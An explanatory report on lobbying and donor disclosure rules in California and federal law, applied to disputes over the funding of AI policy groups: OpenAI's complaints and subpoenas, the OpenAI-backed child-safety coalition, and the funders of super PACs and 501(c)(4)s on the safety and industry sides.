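In California, Mariposa is a lobbyist employer because it hires a lobbying firm. Its advocate is not a lobbyist, because the threshold is one-third of an 80-hour month, or about 27 hours, and the advocate spends only 20 on lobbying. If the advocate spent 30 hours talking to legislators in June, the advocate would become an in-house lobbyist and would have to take a state ethics course and follow the $10 gift limit.

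For the campaign in Congress, the advocate would already be a lobbyist, because 25 percent is above the federal threshold. Mariposa would have to register along with the firm, because its payments to the firm take its costs above $16,000. Unless Mariposa chose to use the tax-law definitions, its federal total would leave out the advertisements and flyers, and readers would see about a third of what the campaign cost.

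Mariposa has few federal duties for the California campaign. Contacts with state legislators are not lobbying contacts under the LDA, so it does not have to file a federal lobbying report. Its next Form 990 will include the $90,300 in its expenses for the year.

If Mariposa dropped the lobbying firm, it would become a $5,000 filer and would still have to report its payments to the advertising agency and the advocate. A federal campaign with only the advocate and the advertisements would fall below the $16,000 threshold, so nobody would have to file.

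None of Mariposa's reports names its donors. Someone who gave Mariposa $60,000 specifically for the advertisements would probably have to file as a $5,000 filer, but someone who gave the same amount for its general budget, without discussing the campaign, probably would not.

The reports may also come too late for people following the bill. Mariposa's report for April to June is due on July 31. If the Legislature passes the bill in August and the governor signs it in September, Mariposa will not have to disclose its spending from those two months until October 31.

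### Audits and fines

California checks its lobbying reports more thoroughly than the federal government does. According to Alliance for Justice (2023), the state audits a random 25 percent of registered lobbying organizations each cycle. The latest federal review sampled only about 100 quarterly reports.

California's auditors should also have better evidence, because filers must keep records for five years, which the LDA does not require. A group that divides an employee's pay between lobbying and other work must record how it calculated the split. The random audits cover registered organizations, so they are unlikely to catch a group that failed to register or a donor who failed to file.

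The FPPC responds to complaints and can start investigations itself. It can fine a filer up to $5,000 per violation. The federal maximum is $200,000, but it may not deter lobbyists much, since federal enforcement consists mostly of reminders.

Significant lobbying cases are uncommon in California too. The FPPC's *Fourth Quarter Update 2025* (2025) listed none, nor did its update for the second quarter of 2026. In the first quarter of 2026, the FPPC listed a reporting case against Charlotte's Web Inc., a lobbyist employer that had registered for the 2019–2020 legislative session. FPPC cases can evidently end several years after the lobbying they concern.

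### The new filing system

The public reads California's lobbying reports on CAL-ACCESS, a state website that dates from 2000. The system periodically crashes and cuts off public access, according to a September 2026 memo to the FPPC, *Prenotice Discussion of Proposed Amendments to Regulations in Response to Statutory Changes* (Bainbridge and Boyd, 2026). Bainbridge and Boyd expected the Secretary of State to certify a replacement in mid-November.

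On October 29, the California Secretary of State's office postponed the launch of the CAL-ACCESS replacement to February 16, 2027, according to the office's *CAL-ACCESS Replacement System Project*. The old system stays in use until then. The office blamed unfinished software, Lathan (2026) reported in *California's outdated campaign website still isn't fixed after 10 years*. The state approved the project in 2016 and expected to finish it in three years. Its projected cost is now $92 million.

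Several changes to the law will take effect only when the Secretary of State certifies the new system. The main one will require all state lobbying filers to file electronically. At present, a new lobbyist employer files only on paper until it spends $2,500 or more in at least one category of reportable payments, according to the FPPC's manual, so someone searching online could miss a small group's first reports.

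Lobbyists will also get their own accounts. They now fill in a paper form and give it to their firm or employer, which sends it to the state with its own filings. The California Secretary of State says lobbyists will register directly in the new system, and the software will flag errors before they submit anything. Reports will also include filers' email addresses.

The main improvement for readers should be the search. Currently, they have to know which form contains the information they want. The California Secretary of State's *CAL-ACCESS Replacement System (CARS) Go-Live Updates* says that the new site will allow searches in plain language and that old filings will move there. This should make it easier to find, for example, every group that paid a particular advertising agency or every client that reported lobbying on an AI bill.

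The changes do not require nonprofits to name their donors. Reports for the last quarter of 2026 are due on January 31, so filers will still use the old system. If the state keeps to the February date, the reports due on April 30, 2027, will be the first regular quarterly lobbying reports filed in the new system.

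## Two California disputes over who was paying

OpenAI has been on both sides of disputes in California about hidden funding for advocacy. In 2025 it accused a small nonprofit of concealing its backers while supporting a bill that threatened OpenAI's plans. Nobody has publicly proved that accusation. In 2026 several child-safety groups discovered that OpenAI was paying for a coalition that had asked for their endorsement, and journalists exposed the company's role.

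### The complaint against the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity

OpenAI started as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it was trying to convert to a for-profit structure. The original version of a California bill, AB 501, would have blocked the conversion, but legislators amended it, according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises to Serve Public Good*. The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) supported the bill. Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, was suing to stop the conversion.

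In July 2025, OpenAI filed a complaint about CANI with the FPPC, California's lobbying regulator. Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025), a summary of Politico's reporting, quotes OpenAI's lawyer, Ann O'Leary, as alleging "multiple violations of the Political Reform Act" but does not list them. OpenAI also accused the group of having hidden ties to Musk, and had already tried to subpoena the group about its funding.

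Breaking lobbying law is different from having a secret backer. A group can fail to report its lobbying even if all its money comes from small donors, or file every required report while taking a billionaire's money.

One of OpenAI's reasons for suspecting Musk was weak. CANI's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners, an elderly couple, told the San Francisco Standard that they had named the company after the street, formerly Tesla Street, and that Musk knew nothing about it. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that the groups OpenAI targeted denied any ties to Musk.

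O'Leary replied that the groups kept avoiding saying who funded them, and that their backers might own stakes in OpenAI's competitors. The couple's explanation accounts for the Tesla Place clue, but it does not show where CANI's money came from. A denial that covers only Musk does not rule out other backers.

The FPPC's quarterly summaries of significant lobbying cases from October 2025 to June 2026 list none against CANI. The summaries cover only enforcement actions that the commissioners have approved, so they do not show whether the agency dismissed the complaint or is still investigating it.

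SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026) describes a second OpenAI complaint to the FPPC, made in February 2026, about a man named Oldham who had proposed AI ballot measures. OpenAI questioned whether Oldham was connected to CANI, which was behind a separate measure. The mother of the late OpenAI whistleblower Suchir Balaji filed CANI's measure on the same day Oldham filed his. Oldham said he had never heard of CANI and had written his proposals himself, with some help from chatbots. SFist still described CANI as an anonymous group.

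### What CANI's lobbying reports could have shown

Even if CANI had followed all of California's rules, they probably would not have identified its donors. A nonprofit's own lobbying reports cover its spending but not its funding. Although CANI has "Coalition" in its name, it had to list its members' payments only if it met the legal definition of a lobbying coalition, which is ten or more persons sharing the cost of a lobbyist or lobbying firm.

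A donor's own report could have revealed more. If a competitor of OpenAI had given CANI $5,000 or more in a quarter to hire lobbyists, it would have had to file a report naming CANI. A donor to CANI's general budget would probably not have had to file unless it knew the money would pay for lobbying.

The FPPC could therefore uphold OpenAI's complaint, fine CANI and make it file missing reports without the public learning any donor's name. CANI would be liable only for violating its own duties. If the only missing report was one that a donor should have filed, the donor would have broken the law.

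### OpenAI's subpoenas

A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence, and it can reach information that lobbying reports leave out. A party to a lawsuit can send one to people or organizations outside the case. OpenAI used Musk's lawsuit to demand documents from its critics. By October 2025, at least seven nonprofits had said they had received subpoenas, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. The nonprofits included Encode, the San Francisco Foundation, the campaign group Ekō and the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI.

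Encode was not a party to the case but had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments against the conversion. It was also working to pass SB 53, California's AI transparency law. In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to the home of Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Encode also received a subpoena. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, reported that the group had three full-time employees.

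OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later posted the document requests. thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, a blog post by a sharp critic of the company, reproduces all nine. They fall into these groups:

| Subject | What OpenAI asked for |
|---|---|
| Encode's funding | The identity of everyone who had contributed, with amounts and dates |
| Musk | Records of any role in founding or funding Encode, or in its work on OpenAI, SB 53 or an open letter to the company |
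| Meta, Mark Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute | Records of communications and coordination about OpenAI or the lawsuit |
| SB 53 | All documents and communications about the bill or its possible effect on OpenAI |
| OpenAI itself | Documents about its governance, its restructuring and bids to buy it |

OpenAI asked for much more funding information than the lobbying laws require groups to disclose. New York's rule, for example, covers only sources that give more than $2,500 toward a group's lobbying, while OpenAI wanted the name of every contributor, regardless of the gift's size or purpose. Encode says employees of every frontier AI company donate to it, so OpenAI could have learned from a complete answer which of its own employees were funding one of its critics.

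Kwon argued that OpenAI had good reason to ask because Encode had sided with Musk without fully disclosing its funding, and OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with its commercial competitors. Kwon called the subpoena a routine step in litigation. He said that requests for "all" documents about SB 53 were standard legal language, and that lawyers on each side normally negotiate such requests down.

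Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI, disagreed. Page accepted that OpenAI could seek evidence about Musk, because it had countersued him over what it called harassment, but thought the requests should be much narrower. Page also said that Encode's court brief already contained information about its funding. Page had worked with several of the subpoenaed groups on a letter opposing the restructuring, and so was not a neutral observer.

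Kwon's explanation is more convincing for Encode than for some of the other recipients. According to Page, neither Ekō nor the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had filed a brief in Musk's case. Kwon replied that Midas was new and had campaigned against the restructuring, which he said raised questions about its funding and possible coordination with Musk. But many people opposed the restructuring for their own reasons, so opposition alone was weak evidence of a link to Musk.

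The request about SB 53 also made it look as though OpenAI was using the lawsuit to learn about its opponents' lobbying. Kwon denied this and said OpenAI had not opposed the bill. But the company had asked Governor Gavin Newsom to treat AI developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed a safety agreement with a US federal agency or joined certain international frameworks. Calvin said this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from important requirements. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly commented on the subpoenas, saying "this doesn't seem great".

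### What the subpoenas revealed

Encode gave OpenAI no documents. According to Calvin, it told OpenAI that it would not provide any because Musk did not fund the group. Calvin separately objected to the demand for private communications and got no reply. According to Kwon, Calvin's lawyer said that some of the requested material did not exist and refused other requests. Kwon said that the period for gathering evidence had closed with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered.

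Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said that if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk funded the group, he would have answered "man I wish". OpenAI had instead asked for all of the group's funding sources and a broad range of documents about OpenAI's governance and investors. Johnston said that answering would in practice have meant listing every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had talked to about the restructuring.

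*OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, August 29, 2025) reported that a federal magistrate judge had blocked OpenAI's further requests for evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy the company, and about any part Meta had played in it, until later in the case. Some of OpenAI's requests to Encode covered the same subjects, but the request for its donor list did not. Calvin also said that a magistrate judge had criticized OpenAI's approach to gathering evidence more generally.

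Neither Calvin nor Kwon described a court order requiring Encode to name its donors or excusing it from doing so. Their dispute therefore did not settle how far the constitutional protection for donor lists covers requests from a private company.

The subpoenas produced no public evidence that Musk had funded Encode, Midas or CANI. Because Kwon posted the document requests, the public learned more about what OpenAI wanted to know than about who funded its critics.

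### The child-safety coalition

OpenAI's own funding became the issue the following year. OpenAI had been competing with Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on media and technology, over ballot measures on children's use of AI. In January 2026 the two combined their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, an agreement Common Sense Media (2026) announced on January 9. The measure would have required AI companies to estimate or check users' ages and given parents more control over their children's use of AI.

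OpenAI's support for the ballot measure was therefore public from the start. Some groups did not know, however, that OpenAI was also behind the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, which contacted them later.

After talks in February, the sponsors put the ballot measure on hold and turned to the Legislature, according to Wikiwand's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. In March, the coalition asked child-safety groups to endorse a list of policy priorities. The San Francisco Standard called the priorities "vague but fairly uncontroversial", so a group could easily have agreed with them without asking who wrote them.

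The Standard reported that lawyers working for OpenAI had founded the coalition. Wilkins, in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding Their Work*, writes that organizers said they had been given no indication of OpenAI's role. At least two organizations withdrew their support when they found out. One anonymous organizer described "a very grimy feeling" and called the coalition's emails "pretty misleading".

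Josh Golin, who runs the nonprofit Fairplay, declined to join after discovering the connection. He did not want OpenAI to write the rules for how it deals with children. His decision shows why the omission mattered, since some groups would have refused to join had they known, whatever they thought of the policies.

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had pledged $10 million to advance the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding* cites that figure and says that neither the coalition's outreach nor its public materials disclosed OpenAI as the main funder. The pledge does not show how much OpenAI had paid the coalition when the emails went out.

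OpenAI had not responded to a request for comment when Gizmodo published *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily Backed by OpenAI*. The company could reasonably say that it had never hidden its support for the ballot measure, but that doesn't explain why the coalition didn't mention OpenAI when it approached groups that might not have connected the two.

Other organizations knew about OpenAI's role in the measure and openly opposed it. In March 2026, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) joined a letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure. EPIC argued that the measure's protections for children were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue.

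### What OpenAI and the coalition had to disclose

California's lobbying law did not require the coalition to tell groups who was funding it when it asked them for endorsements. The law's rules govern reports to the state, not requests for endorsements. Having many endorsers did not legally make the coalition a "lobbying coalition", because the endorsers were not sharing the cost of a lobbyist.

KQED reported that OpenAI had hired lobbyists in Sacramento. That made the company a lobbyist employer, so it also had to report its payments to influence state action. If it paid the coalition $500,000 in February for work on legislation, its report should name the coalition and give the amount.

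That report would not have been due until April 30, so a child-safety group that received the coalition's email in March could not have used the report to decide whether to sign.

Money for the ballot measure falls under campaign finance rules, which require committees to name their larger donors. According to the blog of Mysterium VPN, a software company, which draws on the Standard's reporting, three OpenAI lawyers formed the coalition as a political action committee on January 8. If so, any large payments it received from OpenAI should appear in its campaign reports. But groups that received an email about policy priorities had little reason to search campaign records, and they learned from reporters what the email had left out.

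By August, OpenAI was supporting child-safety legislation under its own name. In a letter to Newsom, *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), the company backed a bill on companion chatbots.

### The ban on fake public support

On July 13, 2026, Newsom signed AB 1736, a law against "astroturfing", or making a campaign appear to have public support that it lacks. California already banned lobbyists and lobbying firms from creating a "fictitious appearance of public favor or disfavor" toward a proposed law or regulation, and from sending officials messages in the name of an invented person or a real person who had not consented. AB 1736 extends both bans to lobbyist employers (Nakano 2026, in *Legislative Update*).

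The change closes a gap in the ban, which previously applied to a company's lobbying firm but not to the company that hired it. The FPPC sponsored the bill, and no legislator in either house voted against it. Nakano's account of the bill does not mention CANI or the child-safety coalition.

The examples below apply the new wording to things a lobbyist employer might do during a campaign for a bill:

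| Conduct | Does the ban cover it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Sending legislators 1,000 emails signed with invented names | Yes | The supporters do not exist |
| Adding a real charity's name to a letter to a senator without asking | Yes | The charity has not consented |
| Secretly paying for a campaign by people who already support the bill | Probably not | The funding is hidden, but the support is real |
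| Collecting endorsements from real groups without saying who is paying | Unclear | The groups agreed, but without knowing an important fact |

AB 1736 takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it does not cover what CANI did in 2025 or what the child-safety coalition did in early 2026.

Even if the law had been in force, it probably would not have covered CANI on the facts now public. It would have applied only if CANI was a lobbyist employer. More importantly, OpenAI complained about who might be funding CANI, and a hidden funder does not make a group's supporters fictitious. OpenAI would have needed evidence that CANI invented supporters or used people's names without permission.

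The child-safety coalition is a closer case. OpenAI was a lobbyist employer, and the coalition made its campaign look like an independent movement. An enforcement lawyer could argue that this created a fictitious appearance of public favor, because at least two groups withdrew as soon as they learned OpenAI was behind it.

The defense would be that the endorsers were real organizations that had read the priorities and agreed to them. The lawyer would also have to show that the endorsements concerned a proposed law or regulation, which could be difficult if the groups had signed only a general list of priorities. The ban on using names without consent would apply only if the coalition had sent officials messages in the groups' names. The FPPC would then have to decide whether consent counts when the person asking for it didn't say who was paying.

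## What other public records reveal about the funders

In August 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode for the names of its donors. One large donor, a charity called the Future of Life Institute, had posted its $250,000 grant to Encode on its own website six months earlier. Neither Encode's lobbying reports nor the public copy of its tax return would have led a reader to that grant. Searching funders' records is often the best way to find out who funds a group.

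This works much better for foundations and charities, which have to list their grants on their tax returns, than for individuals like Lakeside's engineer.

### Where to look

| Record | What it shows | Where the trail stops |
|---|---|---|
| Form 990 of a nonprofit that makes grants | US organizations that received more than $5,000, with the amounts | The public copy does not name the grantmaker's own donors |
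| Form 990-PF, the return for private foundations | Each grant, and the foundation's own large donors | It leaves out anything the same family gives outside the foundation |
| A funder's published list of grants | Whatever the funder chooses to publish | The list may be incomplete |
| A group's own list of donors | Whatever the group chooses to publish | The list may omit donors and amounts |
| Federal Election Commission (FEC) reports | Donors who gave a PAC or super PAC more than $200 in a year, with individuals' employers | The donor may be a 501(c)(4) or an unfamiliar company |

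Readers can search the text of electronically filed returns in ProPublica's database for a group's exact legal name, which may turn up funders they wouldn't have known to check.

### How late the records arrive

A nonprofit that uses the calendar year must file its return by May 15 of the following year, and can extend the deadline to November 15. If a charity made a grant to Northgate in January 2025, its return could be due as late as November 16, 2026 (the 15th is a Sunday), 22 months after the grant. The databases may then take more time to add the return.

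Safety groups' returns show similar delays. *Form 990* (2025), the return of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety charity, covers 2024 and went online in November 2025. In March 2026, the newest figures on ProPublica's page *Future Of Life Institute* were also for 2024.

Foreign records are sometimes available sooner than US ones. Germany's lobby register carries the 2025 accounts of the Future of Life Institute (2026), which its auditors signed on June 16, 2026, five months before the extended deadline for its US return. Accounts don't replace a donor list, though. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 FLI Audited Financials* reports all $21.1 million of that year's donations on one line of the income statement.

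FEC reports reveal donations weeks or months after they are made. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the super PAC Public First in May 2026, and the gift became public in mid-July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). A super PAC can also spend money before it has to disclose who gave it. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a new industry-side super PAC, Building the Future, that reported no donations up to September 30 and then spent $400,000 by mid-October. It must have raised the money in between, so the donors' names would appear only in a later report.

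### Tracing Encode's funders

Encode reported $50,000 in lobbying for the second quarter of 2025. The report lists no funders, but it gives the group's legal name, Encode AI Corporation, which a reader needs to search other records.

The first match is the grant from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI's *Encode* (2025) gives the amount, describes the purpose as general support and is dated February 1, 2025. FLI groups the grant with its 2024 grants. If FLI paid the money that year, its 2024 Form 990 should also list the grant, but that return wasn't due until May 2025 at the earliest.

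Encode does not appear in the Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants*, but that page covers only some of the year's grants, so the omission isn't evidence that FLI stopped funding Encode.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists a larger recommendation of $516,000 for Encode AI Corporation, again as general support. The fund organizes grant rounds in which outside evaluators advise a wealthy donor, here Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. The total includes $234,000 already due to Encode as a "speculation grant", an advance awarded before the round ended, which left $282,000. The fund cautions that some recommendations may never become grants.

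Encode has also received money from organizations linked to Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay. The Washington Examiner reported that Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, told Politico in 2023 that Omidyar's philanthropies were the group's main source of funds. More recent tax filings showed that grantmakers linked to Omidyar were still giving to Encode.

The FLI grant and the Tallinn recommendation add up to $766,000. These figures don't show who paid for the $50,000 of lobbying, because Encode can spend general support on salaries, research or lobbying in any state. To work out how much Encode depends on either funder, a reader would need its total income, from its Form 990. The amounts on the public copy of Schedule B should also help. Someone who found an entry for $250,000 could tentatively match it to FLI, then see how much of the remaining money had no known source.

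Because of Tallinn's nationality, the LDA's rule on foreign funders might require Encode to name him if his money financed a major part of its activities and came from him personally or from a foreign organization. The announcement lists Tallinn as the source but does not give Encode's budget or show whether a US entity makes the payment.

The fund's announcement also shows that three evaluators in one track accounted for $504,000 of the $516,000. One was Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduced OpenAI's document requests to Encode on his blog and sharply criticized OpenAI. Another chose to remain anonymous. The announcement does not show how much each evaluator wanted to give Encode, but Mowshowitz's role as an evaluator, which no lobbying or tax form would have revealed, is useful to anyone weighing his account of the dispute.

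### A group that doesn't name its donors

The Secure AI Project does not publish its donors, but Tallinn's support for it is public. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators recommended $383,000 for the group, which had already received a speculation grant of $520,000. Under the fund's rules, only the larger figure counts, so the group's total was $520,000, slightly more than Encode's.

Encode gives readers a list of funders to start from, while readers have to look for the Secure AI Project's funders one at a time and can't tell when they have found them all. The project's leader, Nick Beckstead, used to work for Open Philanthropy, which is a good reason to check Open Philanthropy's grants, but his past job there is not evidence that it funded the project.

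According to the same announcement, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a 501(c)(4), was set to receive $772,000 from Tallinn, and its sister charity $433,911. A reader who looked only at the Action Fund's support would miss more than a third of what Tallinn was giving the two groups.

Published grant lists can also overstate what groups receive. About $9.7 million of the $34.3 million the fund recommended in 2025 was in matching pledges, which Tallinn would pay only if the recipients raised money from other donors. A matching pledge made up $1,392,000 of the $1,607,000 recommended for MIRI.

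### How the original giver drops out of sight

Suppose the retired engineer from the Lakeside example puts $100,000 into a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity known as the sponsor. The sponsor legally owns the money and makes grants on the engineer's advice. The engineer can take a tax deduction immediately and recommend grants years later. The sponsor's Form 990 lists the recipient of each grant, but the public copy does not connect the grant to the engineer. A large sponsor may hold many thousands of accounts, so a reader can learn almost nothing about the donor from the sponsor's name.

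Many sponsors allow grants only to charities. If a charity receives money from an account at one of these sponsors and makes a grant to its sister 501(c)(4), a reader can trace the money from the 501(c)(4) to the charity and then to the sponsor, but no further.

Some wealthy people give through a limited liability company (LLC) instead of a foundation, and an LLC does not file a public return listing its grants. An LLC that gives to a super PAC appears in FEC reports, but readers may not recognize the name, and states such as Delaware do not publish the names of an LLC's owners. FEC rules require super PACs to attribute gifts from some LLCs to the people who own them, but not gifts from an LLC that is taxed as a corporation.

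Even an ordinary company can give through a related entity. Transformer reported that Perplexity, an AI company with government contracts, had given $100,000 to the industry super PAC Leading the Future through a separate entity called Perplex AI. Federal contractors may not contribute to super PACs. The similar names made this connection easy to spot, but a less similar name could have hidden it.

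Some intermediaries exist for ordinary administrative reasons. A new project without its own tax-exempt status often uses a fiscal sponsor, an established nonprofit that receives and manages its money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1,635,000 for the AI Policy Institute but listed The Hack Foundation as the receiving charity. The fund's announcement names both organizations, but a tax return might list the grant only under the foundation's name, so a search for the institute would miss it.

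Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* similarly investigated the industry side, beginning with the Digital First Project, which advocated market-friendly technology policies but was not a legal entity. Its director, Nathan Leamer, said it was part of American Resolve, a 501(c)(4). A vice president at the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory set up American Resolve in 2022, when Leamer was also a vice president there.

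American Resolve's tax returns showed clearly where its money went:

| Year | Income | Expenses | Paid to Targeted Victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $505,000 | $266,405 | $200,405 |
| 2023 | $547,000 | $399,473 | $344,038 |

The firm received 75 percent of the group's spending in the first year and 86 percent in the second. The returns also listed the group's officers, who had links to the firm, but not anyone who had provided the income. A 501(c)(4)'s Form 990 typically shows who runs the group and which businesses it pays, but readers have to look elsewhere for its donors.

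### Public First Action

The same gap attracted much more attention when a safety group began passing money to super PACs. Former members of Congress Brad Carson and Chris Stewart founded Public First Action, a 501(c)(4). Carson also co-founded ARI, a separate organization.

On February 12, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it was giving the group $20 million. The announcement described the policies the money would support, such as transparency rules for AI models and controls on chip exports, but did not mention any restriction on election spending. Many journalists understood the gift as money for candidates, as in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

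In April, Transformer asked Anthropic whether its gift to Public First Action complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had barred the group from using the money to influence federal elections. According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, neither the company nor the group had disclosed this restriction before, and journalists had assumed in prominent news stories that the money could be used for that purpose.

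Three super PACs work with Public First Action: Public First, the Democratic-leaning Jobs and Democracy, and the Republican-leaning Defending Our Values. They had reported $3.48 million in election spending, but the FEC's records showed only one payment from Public First Action, for $50,000.

Quarterly reports later that month showed that Public First Action had given the super PACs at least $5.5 million. Six individuals had also given directly, including Anthropic researchers Jan Leike and Peter Lofgren. The largest individual donor was Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who gave $500,000.

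Transformer concluded that unnamed donors supplied the $5.5 million. This conclusion is sound if Public First Action kept to Anthropic's condition, and nothing suggests it didn't. The records do not show how many donors there were or whether they knew the money would go to super PACs.

Anthropic's gift may still have made the election spending easier. If it covered the group's staff and educational work, more of the other donations could go to super PACs. The gift may also have raised the amount of election work the group could legally do. Under the usual reading of the law, a 501(c)(4) must keep election work below half of its spending, so $20 million spent on education allows nearly $20 million of election spending with other donors' money.

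The boundary between the two kinds of spending is also unclear. One Public First Action ad campaign praised a New Jersey congressman and asked voters to call him in support of AI safeguards. Because the ads did not tell people how to vote, the IRS might not treat the campaign as election activity.

Public First Action listed "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue, which Transformer found hard to reconcile with the group passing on money in a way that hid the donors. The magazine acknowledged that transparency about AI models and transparency about donors serve different purposes. Safety reports let the public judge whether an AI model is dangerous, while campaign finance reports help prevent corruption and show voters who is trying to influence them.

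Cohen told Transformer that using a 501(c)(4) in this way "seems pretty standard", and Transformer agreed that the structure was not uncommon in Washington. That is a reasonable answer to any suggestion that the group did something unusual, but it does not explain why a group that wants companies to be more open should follow the standard practice. Public First Action declined to comment on its donors as a matter of general policy.

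Several AI company employees have made political donations under their own names. Besides the two Anthropic researchers, Curi named an OpenAI researcher, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, among the donors to pro-safety candidates and causes. Public First Action did not say that its donors feared for their jobs. That might be a better defense of keeping their names private if some of them, like some of Encode's donors, work for AI companies.

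The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, was due to receive up to $783,000 from Tallinn in the 2025 round, and the Future of Life Institute's *2024 Grants* includes a grant for Tarbell's reporting program. Transformer's criticism of Public First Action therefore does not come from the industry's side. These financial links are a reason to read its industry coverage more carefully, although anyone can check the FEC reports and tax returns it cites.

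Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million by June 30, including $20 million in the previous ten days. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing beyond its first $20 million, which would mean more than $60 million came from other sources.

In July, Anthropic (2026) announced a second gift of $20 million, bringing its total to $40 million. This time it stated the restriction openly and described it more broadly than in April. The group could not use either gift to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office.

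Hashim and Irwin reported that by October, Public First had given a further $3 million to a separate super PAC. A reader who starts with that super PAC's report finds Public First, whose own report may lead to Public First Action. The donors behind that 501(c)(4) are three steps away from the spending.

### Build American AI and Innovation Council Action

Build American AI has one known funder, the super PAC Leading the Future. Readers can look up the super PAC's donors, who include Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, but cannot tell whose money went to Build American AI.

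The rest of its funding is as hard to trace as Public First Action's. Leamer, who became Build American AI's executive director, oversaw a $10 million advertising campaign for a federal law that would override state AI rules. When Transformer asked him who funded Build American AI, American Resolve and the Digital First Project, he did not list donors for any of them. He replied that Transformer's own funders wanted to stop American leadership in AI, which may be a fair reason to be skeptical of the magazine but doesn't identify the three groups' donors.

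Innovation Council Action reveals even less about its funders. It is a 501(c)(4) that supports the Trump administration's approach to AI regulation and is led by Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff. The group said it planned to spend $100 million, but that does not show how much it has raised. Transformer did not identify any donors in its April coverage.

| | Public First Action | Build American AI | Innovation Council Action |
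|---|---|---|---|
| Known funders | Anthropic, $40 million by July 2026 | Leading the Future | None identified by April 2026 |
| How the funding became public | Anthropic announced it | Leading the Future's link to the group is public | It did not |
| Gave money to super PACs by April 2026? | Yes, at least $5.5 million | No | No, but Transformer expected it to create one |

Anthropic chose to announce its gift to Public First Action, which is the largest publicly known gift to any of the three. Public First Action was also the only one of the three passing money to super PACs in April, a practice in which donor anonymity deprives voters of information they would otherwise get.

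In April, Leading the Future and its affiliated super PACs had disclosed $50 million in donations but claimed to have raised $125 million. The larger figure may have included pledges, which do not appear as donations in FEC reports until the money arrives. Brockman and his wife gave in a "personal capacity", so the records show their names rather than OpenAI's. OpenAI said it was staying out of the midterms.

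A super PAC's spending can also be hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke the FEC's disclosure rules. The allegation is about how the network reported its spending, so it does not contradict Transformer's finding that Leading the Future names its donors.

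Being named has affected those donors. According to Curi, Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI employees objected. An anonymous donor to any of the three 501(c)(4)s would not have faced that pressure.

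## What the filings show about safety groups and the AI industry

Safety groups report far less federal lobbying than the AI industry does. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund reported about $310,000 for 2025, and Meta reported more than $26 million. The exact size of the gap is hard to interpret because organizations can choose between different definitions of lobbying, some published totals probably count the same money twice, and Meta also lobbies on many subjects besides AI.

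### How to read a federal spending figure

Every total on an LD-2, the quarterly lobbying report, is a good-faith estimate. The Lobbying Disclosure Act has no detailed accounting rules, so an organization needs only a reasonable system that it follows honestly. In one example from the Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate, an organization asks its professional staff to track the share of their time they spend lobbying, then applies the average to its whole budget. In another, an organization reports the full cost of its Washington office, plus any events and outside lobbyists that the office doesn't pay for. Two organizations that do the same amount of lobbying could therefore report quite different totals without breaking any rules.

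Rounding to the nearest $10,000 matters only for small sums. In another example from the guidance, a firm that earns $5,700 from a client reports $10,000. Encode's $50,000 for the second quarter of 2025 could be anything from $45,000 to $55,000, but a $5,000 error is negligible in a figure as large as Meta's.

An organization with its own lobbyists must also tick a box to show which definition of lobbying it used.

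| Method | Definition | Who may use it | Does it include state and grassroots lobbying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The LDA's own | Any organization with in-house lobbyists | No |
| B | Section 6033(b)(8) of the tax code | Charities that must report their lobbying expenses to the IRS | Yes |
| C | Section 162(e) of the tax code | Companies other than lobbying firms, and trade associations and other exempt groups that already use section 162(e) for their taxes | Yes |

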